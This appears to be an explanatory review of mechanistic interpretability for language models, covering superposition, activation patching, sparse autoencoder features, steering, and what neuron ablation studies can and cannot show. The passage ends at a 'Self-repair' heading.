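# Single-unit features and input-output circuits as explanations of language models

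## What are features and circuits, and how do researchers intervene on them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers try to turn a trained network into steps that a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They study language models in two main ways. In a single-unit study, they pick out one thing inside the model, ask what it represents, then change it and watch the output. In a circuit study, they trace which parts of the model help produce the output from the input, and what passes between those parts. For example, a capable model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A single-unit researcher might look for an internal quantity that tracks Italy and check whether raising it makes the model more likely to name Italian cities. A circuit researcher would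 try to trace the whole chain of computation from "Colosseum" to "Rome".

Single-unit work comes from neuroscience, where researchers spent decades looking for the stimulus that best excites a given cell in the visual cortex. Researchers studying early image networks adopted their methods. In *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that a network's weights connect its features into circuits. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, starting with toy versions of at most two layers.

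### One pass through a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that represents "Colosseum" as four tokens. An embedding table supplies a starting vector for each token, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each head and MLP block adds its result to the vector.

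An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to average a transformed copy of the vectors found there, and adds the result to the current position. In the Colosseum prompt, a head could in this way carry information about the landmark to the last word, "in", where the model predicts what comes next. An MLP block handles one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the whole step as

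$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the sum of what the attention heads of that layer add, and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP block adds. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. (Transformers also rescale the vector before each block takes it in. Most accounts of circuits leave this out, and so do the formulas below.)

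Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the output of every head and every MLP block at that position. The model can therefore be naturally represented as a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLP blocks and the final output. An edge runs from each node to every later one, because a later node's input still includes what earlier nodes added, unless something in between has cancelled it. The number of edges grows quickly, and even a toy model with two layers, each with two heads and one MLP block, has eight nodes and 26 edges.

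Elhage and colleagues also expand the sum into end-to-end paths. In a one-layer model without MLP blocks, there is one path through each head and one direct path from embedding to output. The direct path uses only the current token, so it can contribute only a tendency for one token to follow another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". With more layers, paths can run through several heads in turn, and tracing them becomes the main difficulty.

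### Units, components and circuits

Inside an MLP block the computation is

$$f = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at that point and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron is one coordinate of the activations after $\sigma$ and before $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron, when active, adds a multiple of its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

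The word is worth keeping for this one place because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing. Rotating the residual stream and all the matrices that connect to it in the same way would give a model with identical behaviour. Inside the MLP block, the nonlinearity means that a rotation would generally change the model's behaviour, so it at least makes sense to ask what a single coordinate means there.

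A direction is any weighted combination of coordinates, either in the stream or among the neurons. A neuron is the special case where all the weight is on one coordinate. A learned feature is one entry in a dictionary that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of directions, meaning that only a few entries are active at once. They usually do this with a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A unit is any one of these things that a researcher examines or changes. A component is larger than a unit and is a whole attention head or MLP block.

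A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of the units or components that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour and the connections between them. Olah and colleagues took features as the nodes and the network's weights as the edges. Later authors widened the term to include whole components, according to Rai and colleagues, who give an example with two attention heads. In a text where "urs" has followed "D" (in the name "Dursley"), one head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, the other head uses that record to raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

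"Feature" on its own is a looser term. Here it means a property of the input, such as the text being about Italy. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define satisfactorily and worked with three provisional definitions.

### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues saw no property that all three share. Polysemantic neurons make single units hard to interpret and circuits even harder. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

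The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. It works because features can still be told apart when their directions overlap a little. For example, a network can store features A, B and C in two coordinates by giving them directions 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero. If only A is active, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. The method works equally well when only B or only C is active. But when A and B are both active, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87), and each is read back as 0.5 instead of 1, a loss called interference.

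Now zero one coordinate, as a researcher testing a single neuron would do. The readings, in the order A, B, C, become:

| Active feature | Nothing changed | Coordinate 1 set to zero | Coordinate 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Zeroing coordinate 1 removes A and reduces B and C by a quarter. Zeroing coordinate 2 leaves A unchanged but makes B and C indistinguishable. Someone who saw only the effect on A might label coordinate 1 "the A neuron" and miss its role in B and C. Knowing A's direction is also not enough to remove A alone. Coordinate 1 lies exactly along that direction, but zeroing it still weakens B and C because the three directions overlap.

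Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They gave small networks twenty features of decreasing importance and five coordinates to store them in. When all the features were always active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. A purely linear network, without the cut at zero, never stored more than five. So superposition helps when features seldom occur together and the network can filter out small errors. Both conditions are plausible for language, where most topics are absent from most sentences, though the researchers say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

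Superposition affects the connections in a circuit as well as its nodes. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat it as a central obstacle to understanding how a model works in general from its weights, since some weights between features may be by-products of superposition. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAE features do. The polysemanticity of neurons therefore does not settle whether to use neurons or SAE features as units.

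### Measuring an effect: the logit difference

To say how much an intervention changed the output, researchers need a number. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in", which a model continues with "Paris". The usual measure for such a pair is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one:

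$$\text{LD} = \text{logit(Rome)} - \text{logit(Paris)} = (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot h^{L}$$

where $u_{\text{Rome}}$ and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ are the two tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix and $h^L$ is the final state of the residual stream at the word "in". The right-hand side shows that the logit difference is itself a direction in the stream. Each component's output has some length along that direction, so one can divide the total among the components by simple addition. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models represent causation and antithesis, applies the same formula to the answers "able" and "unable".

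The subtraction also removes effects that researchers don't want to count, such as that of a component that raises the logits of all city names equally. Probabilities are a less consistent measure, because the same change in the logit difference can change them by very different amounts. If Rome and Paris were the only candidates, raising the difference from 0 to 2 would raise the probability of Rome from 50 to 88 per cent, but raising it from 4 to 6 would raise the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. A component that made the same contribution in both cases would seem much less important in the second.

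On this measure, an intervention that merely breaks the model will look like a partial recovery of "Rome". The logit difference is strongly negative in the Louvre run, and breaking the model pulls the two logits together, which raises the difference towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### The interventions

Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt (these numbers are invented), and a researcher suspects that one MLP block at the word "in" contributes to the change.

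In the crudest test, zero ablation, researchers run the Colosseum prompt, replace the block's output with zeros and measure how far the +4 falls. Zero is an arbitrary value that the later layers may never have received during training, so a drop might reflect the unusual input and be poor evidence of what the block contributes. Mean ablation uses the block's average output over many prompts instead. This is usually closer to normal, but an average can also be unnatural. For example, if the outputs lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real output falls.

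In resampling ablation, the replacement is a value the block actually produces on a single other input, here the Louvre prompt. The researcher chooses what to test by choosing that input. The Louvre prompt changes only the landmark. To keep the landmark and change the language, the researcher could use "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead.

Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Resampling ablation is one case, which copies the activation from the altered prompt's run into the original's. A researcher can also copy in the other direction, putting the Colosseum activation into the Louvre run. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated patching in a real model. They copied the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from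 "Rome" to "Paris". Before patching, they had decoded that state by applying the unembedding matrix to it early, a technique called the logit lens, and found "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. The decoding shows that the state contains information about France, but the patch is needed to show that changing the state changes the answer.

These interventions all act on nodes. To test an edge, researchers use path patching, which sends the copied activation to only one chosen later component, while all other components receive the original activation.

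In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs, rather than replacing activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. On the Colosseum prompt, one might add a direction that tracks France and see whether "Paris" becomes more likely than "Rome". The direction can come from a learned feature. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, for example, used SAE features of Llama-3-8B to change that model's behaviour. Because the researcher chooses $\alpha$, steering may produce values that the model never reaches on its own.

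### Necessity and sufficiency

The direction of patching determines what it tests. Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the activation is necessary, meaning that the behaviour breaks without it. Copying from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, or denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when everything before and alongside it still comes from the Louvre prompt. With the invented numbers, noising the MLP block might take the logit difference from +4 to −2, three quarters of the distance between the two runs. Denoising it might take the difference from −4 only to +1, or five eighths of the distance.

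The gap can be much wider, for example when two attention heads carry information about the landmark to the MLP block that raises the score for "Rome", and a researcher patches one of these heads.

| How the MLP block depends on the heads | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | "Rome" is lost, so the head is necessary | "Rome" does not return, so the head is not sufficient |
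| Either will do | "Rome" survives, so the head is not necessary | "Rome" returns, so the head is sufficient |

A researcher who ran only noising experiments would conclude, in the second case, that neither head mattered. Real models do contain such backups.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, because a sufficient component may still depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which combines the two words and raises "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Noising, in this example, identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. A successful denoising experiment thus identifies a cross-section of the circuit through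 which all the relevant information passes, but doesn't show what lies upstream. Zero ablation is not clearly noising or denoising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (the models that score answers during training), lists it separately as a way to measure the effect of removing a component when no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

Both conclusions hold only for the pair of prompts used to reach them. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre can find the parts of the model that treat the two landmarks differently. The parts that make the model answer with a city rather than a country have much the same activations in both runs, so swapping those activations changes almost nothing, even if the answer depends heavily on them. To find these parts, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching between "The Colosseum is in the city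 of" and "The Colosseum is in the ...".

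## How is a behaviour traced to a single neuron or learned feature?

Every intervention described so far needs a target, but a model has far too many units to test each one in full. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 131,072 candidates in a single layer of the model for the learned feature that best matches a concept such as Portuguese text. Researchers therefore first rank the units with a score that is quick to compute. They label the highest-ranked units from the texts that activate them most, intervene on a few, and compare the results with the same intervention on random units.

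### The sentiment neuron

An early case needed only a crude ranking of units. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford and colleagues trained a model to predict the text of more than 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time. They wanted to know whether this would produce a representation of sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable or hostile. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, so its "neuron" was one coordinate of a hidden state rather than of an MLP block.

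*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), which reused the method, describes how to find the neuron. A researcher plots the values of the hidden units over several collections of reviews and looks by eye for a unit whose values fall into two groups. Setting that unit to +1 while the model writes makes the text positive, and setting it to −1 makes the text negative. Each setting acts as a control for the other because only the sign differs. This comparison doesn't show whether some other unit would have worked as well.

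The search succeeded because sentiment happened to line up with a single neuron. Because of superposition, many other properties probably don't, so researchers look for those in learned features instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE turns a vector of activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The encoder computes the activation of feature $i$ as

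$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction $d_i$ and adds the directions up in proportion to the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

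The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5, so a feature with a direction of length 1 and an activation of 2 adds 10 to the loss, and it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 10. Most features therefore stay at zero on most tokens. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ because without it the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

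The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were not active on any token in a sample of 10 million. Later SAEs often replace ReLU with other ways of keeping few features active, but the encoder and decoder work in much the same way.

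This loss does not depend on what the model does next, so training can produce a feature that improves the reconstruction but has almost no effect on the output. Choosing a feature is therefore a separate problem.

### Ranking and labelling

The most common scores use only activations. To find features of Spanish text, a researcher runs the model on Spanish and non-Spanish prompts and identifies the features that are reliably more active on the Spanish ones. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, do this with a rank-sum test, which checks whether the activations in one group tend to rank above those in the other. Some of the thousands of features will pass by chance, so they correct for the number of tests. They also discard features whose difference is statistically significant but tiny.

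A linear probe uses the same records to predict a target, such as the log-probability of the right answer, from a feature's activation. The researcher fits a regression and uses the coefficient as the feature's score.

Gradient times activation estimates a feature's effect on the logit difference through the rest of the model. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, the change in the logit difference per small step in each coordinate of $x$. Removing feature $i$ moves $x$ by $-f_i d_i$, so the estimated effect is $-f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$. The same backward pass gives this attribution score for every feature at that layer.

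To label a unit, researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask what the texts have in common. Such labels can miss what the unit mainly responds to. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature that was labelled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", although it responded to informal French. To test a label, their system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then measures the activations and revises the label, up to four times.

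A revised label ranked first for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a random ranking of one original and four revisions would put a revision first 80 per cent of the time. The French example is more persuasive because all four revisions named the missing property and ranked above the original.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

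An SAE never rebuilds $x$ exactly, and a careful intervention leaves the remainder alone. Take an invented state with two coordinates, $x = (5.5, 5)$. Feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and activation 2, feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5, and the biases are zero. The decoder gives

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$$

and the reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x} = (0.5, 1)$. Suppose the gradient of the logit difference is (0.1, 0.3).

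| Intervention | State passed to later layers | Change from $x$ | Estimated change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5.5, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Ablate feature 2, keep the error | (2.5, 1) | (−3, −4) | −1.5 |
| Ablate feature 2, drop the error | (2, 0) | (−3.5, −5) | −1.85 |
| Steer by +5 along feature 2, keep the error | (8.5, 9) | (3, 4) | +1.5 |

When the researcher keeps the error, the state moves only along feature 2's direction. If the researcher passes on only the edited reconstruction, this also deletes the error and wrongly attributes an extra 0.35 to the feature. This is a risk in practice because even an SAE that explains 65 per cent of the variance leaves about a third of it in the error.

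### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known learned feature, number 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, is labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge. To support this label, Templeton and colleagues wanted evidence that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a related way.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* checked the label of its Golden Gate Bridge feature by using a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate roughly 1,000 activating examples against a rubric. Claude 3 Opus rated the examples with strong activations as highly consistent with the label. Weaker activations also occurred on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The commentary *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security,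 because most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

For the second, the researchers amplified the feature. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally says that it has none. With the feature amplified, it stopped giving that answer, in what Anthropic called an identity crisis, and Anthropic also reported that its replies began to focus on the bridge. Comparison with the unmodified model shows that strong amplification brings the bridge into unrelated conversations, but it provides little evidence about what the feature contributes at the weak activations discussed in the commentary.

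Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will change its text, so later studies add random controls. Tan and colleagues generate each reply once without steering, once steered along the chosen feature, and once steered along a random direction of the same length. A judge rates how strongly each reply expresses the target concept, and the feature's score counts only the improvement over the higher-rated control.

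By this measure, the agents chose features that recognised the concept well but produced it poorly. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating texts about the concept from lookalikes, against 98.9 for features that human experts had selected. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 against the experts' 57.8, though some of the experts' features came from public presets for steering, which gave them an advantage on this test.

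### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this pattern by separating two roles. An input feature detects something in the text, while an output feature promotes particular tokens in what the model writes. To tell them apart, they apply the unembedding matrix to a feature's decoder direction and take the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they steer the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how far the best-placed token $t$ from the list rises:

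$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{\text{rank}(t)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the token's probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in layer 8 of the model both activates on and favours "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Steering it gently has no effect, while steering it hard makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that favours "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at moderate strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In a random sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features the last third.

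Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and raised the average number of target tokens in a steered text from 0.5 or 0.6 to about 1. Discarding the same number at random did not significantly increase this average. The test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success are both based on the same 20 tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text, is a more independent check. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it over the published scores for SAE steering. Some of that improvement comes from their rerun of the benchmark, which gave higher scores even before feature selection. Within the rerun, feature selection raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31, still well below plain prompting, which scored about 1.07. Their steering also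 replaces the original activation with the edited SAE reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, so the measured effects include the loss of whatever the SAE missed.

Later papers select features differently. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token, and reports better steering than with the output score on all three models it covers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering. An SAE often splits one concept across several features, and those pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the concept steered about equally well, including some whose scores were too low to be selected.

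### Do discovery scores predict effects?

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a score based on activations usually can't predict what an intervention will do. Suppose, for example, that two coordinates of the state always have the same value on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate fits the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but steering that coordinate doesn't change the output. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because only an intervention moves one coordinate without the other.

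Guo and colleagues then measured the gap on GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the reconstruction error in place. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the state only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

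Overall, when an ablation had any effect, the gradient score predicted its sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below chance largely because it read only the last token of the prompt, where many of the features were never active. Its prediction for those features was zero, which counted as wrong. In a separate comparison on new prompts, ablating sets of features chosen by gradient had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient, for every model and task.

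Gradient scores are also limited because they describe small changes. They remained accurate when the researchers steered a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, but at five times that strength they were very inaccurate for most features. A researcher who wants to amplify a feature very strongly can use the scores to shortlist features but still has to run the intervention.

### One feature, different effects

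Ablating a feature always moves the model's internal state along the same line, but later layers may turn that movement into different changes in the output depending on the context, even if the feature is well chosen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated individual features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in the logits.

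Features tied to a fact, such as a city's country, were expected to differ from features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, which have been called pointer-like. These pointer-like features matter to the tasks. Ablating nine of them together cut accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

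Yet only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features pushed the logits in one consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, since a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different tokens. The features tied to facts were somewhat more orderly. Depending on the type of SAE, 14 to 36 per cent of those with enough data had effects confined to a few directions, but a single consistent direction was still rare. The results come from one layer of a small model, and most of the pointer-like features fitted none of the study's geometric patterns. They are still evidence that a clear label and a large ablation effect don't guarantee that steering a feature will work the same way in every prompt.

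### Steering in both directions

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) label a feature by the effect of changing it. They studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents who is speaking: the default assistant, an assigned persona such as a janitor or a dog, or a character in a story. Ablation was of little use because, in a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour they already knew it was tied to. They suggest that the SAE had spread the same information over several features and that the model could recover it from other tokens, so a feature may contribute to a behaviour even if removing it has no visible effect.

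They instead steered on 12 prompts, adding each feature's direction at plus and minus twice its peak activation. A language model compared the 72 resulting texts with unsteered ones and described the change. On a sample of the texts, its judgements of whether the effect was present matched a human annotator's in 92 per cent of cases.

Steering features both up and down revealed links that the texts activating them would not suggest. One feature in layer 9 was active in all the story samples but only 4.3 per cent of the assistant samples. Strengthening it made the writing more literary, while weakening it brought back the assistant, which seemed to be attempting a story or role from the outside, often with an introductory remark.

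Pushes this strong carry the opposite risk to ablation, because they can produce an effect even when the feature has no special role. A feature qualified if it produced its effect in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more of the six groups of prompts and signs. Danilov and colleagues put 50 random directions per layer through the same test, and 36 passed at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. Most of these had no coherent effect across the groups, and none made the model behave more like the assistant. The lack of assistant-like effects is suggestive but not conclusive, because such effects were rare among the selected features too. At the same rates, only three or four of the 86 random directions that passed would be expected to show them.

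## What does changing one unit prove about what that unit does?

Suppose ablating a unit labelled "Italy" makes a model less likely to answer "Rome". A researcher might make three claims based on this result. The effect claim is that changing the unit changes the output. The content claim is that it does so because the unit's value tracks whether the text is about Italy. The use claim is that the model normally relies on the unit, so differences in its value between texts help determine the answer. An ablation directly tests only the effect claim, and even for that claim a null result can be misleading.

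### An OR network with a constant unit

Take an invented network that decides whether a text is about Italy. Unit A is 1 if the text names an Italian landmark, and unit B is 1 if it contains an Italian word. Otherwise they are 0. Unit C is 1 on every text. The output is

$$y = \min(A + B,\; C)$$

Since C is always 1, the output is 1 whenever A or B is active, which makes this an OR network.

| Intervention | Output on a text with a landmark and an Italian word | Output on a text with a landmark only |
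|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 1 |
| A set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| B set to zero | 1 | 1 |
| A and B set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| C set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| C replaced by its value on another text | 1 | 1 |

When the text contains both clues, A and B can each substitute for the other, like the two interchangeable attention heads described earlier, so neither looks important when zeroed alone. But A is essential when the text contains only a landmark, so whether a unit looks important can depend on the example.

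Unit C is misleading in the opposite way. Zeroing it removes the answer on every text about Italy, but C is 1 on every text, so it carries no information about Italy. Resampling reveals this because it replaces 1 with 1, so the answer doesn't change.

### Removing the "Lion King" neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers can understand most neurons in modern models directly. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. One demonstration uses a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then name Scar, the villain who killed Simba's father.

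Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" before Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. With them removed, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. This difference is good evidence that the "Lion King" neurons affect the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model needs all 18 of them, or whether removing some other set of 18 would have had the same effect.

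In the single-author preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated these questions in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so every one can be tested. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons, so the results are relevant to this kind of demonstration but don't show whether the original was right.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected the six neurons that most reduced the logit difference when zeroed, then added the next six by a gradient estimate to include neurons that have little effect when zeroed alone. All interventions acted on the last token of the prompt.

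Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the logit difference by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect of zeroing the whole group was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing each neuron separately. The effect also held for rephrased questions, and on ten new questions zeroing the same neurons cut the logit difference by 24 per cent. From these results, a researcher could easily have reported finding a group of neurons for capital cities.

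Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the logit difference changed by at most 1 per cent. The activations were nearly constant: they typically differed by 0.12 between questions, compared with a usual size of 2.53. These neurons behaved like unit C. They may still carry something that all the questions share, such as the two-option format, which this test would miss because every replacement came from the same kind of question. But the study found no sign that they carry information specific to Paris.

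### How many of the neurons matter?

The second study used questions closer to the riddle, where the wrong answer is meaningful. For example, the final answer to "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" is "Paris", and the intermediate answer, which Yavuz calls the bridge, is "France". Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each model, kept those it could answer both whole and in parts. This left 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B.

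This time, Yavuz selected neurons by their effect under patching. For example, Yavuz copied activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the model's run on the full question, which asks who killed that character's father. If the neurons carry the current answer, this should push the model from "Scar" towards "Simba".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
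|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching 12 neurons makes the bridge score higher than the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

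The patch typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a different group, which Yavuz had selected by zero ablation, lowered the answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the bridge's by only 2.7. So if the output switches from "Scar" to "Simba" after a removal, this may be more because "Scar" lost support than because "Simba" gained it.

Even the patching effect is only partly due to the bridge. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the logit difference still fell by 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model. The matching patch lowered it by 152 to 189 per cent, and any drop above 100 per cent flips the answer. The unrelated patch contains no "Simba", so much of its effect must be disruption. The neurons were still fairly specific to their own question. Patching them also worked on rephrasings of that question,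 but on other questions, patching them with activations from the matching first step lowered the logit difference by only 9 to 18 per cent.

For every question that flipped, the smallest sufficient subset had between one and eight neurons, so the full group was never necessary. There may be a simpler explanation for many of the disjoint subsets than the OR network they resemble. If neurons' effects add up, and the whole group moves the logit difference by more than twice the amount needed, each half can flip the answer alone without any special backup. Yavuz's data fit this explanation fairly well. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the logit difference started below 4, but only 4 of the 13 where it started higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

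The study is also small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question, and it defines a subset as minimal only within the 12 candidates. It still shows that an intervention can be correctly described as changing 18 particular neurons even if they are not the smallest or the only group that would work. A whole circuit can likewise be neither the smallest nor the only one that would work.

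### Self-repair

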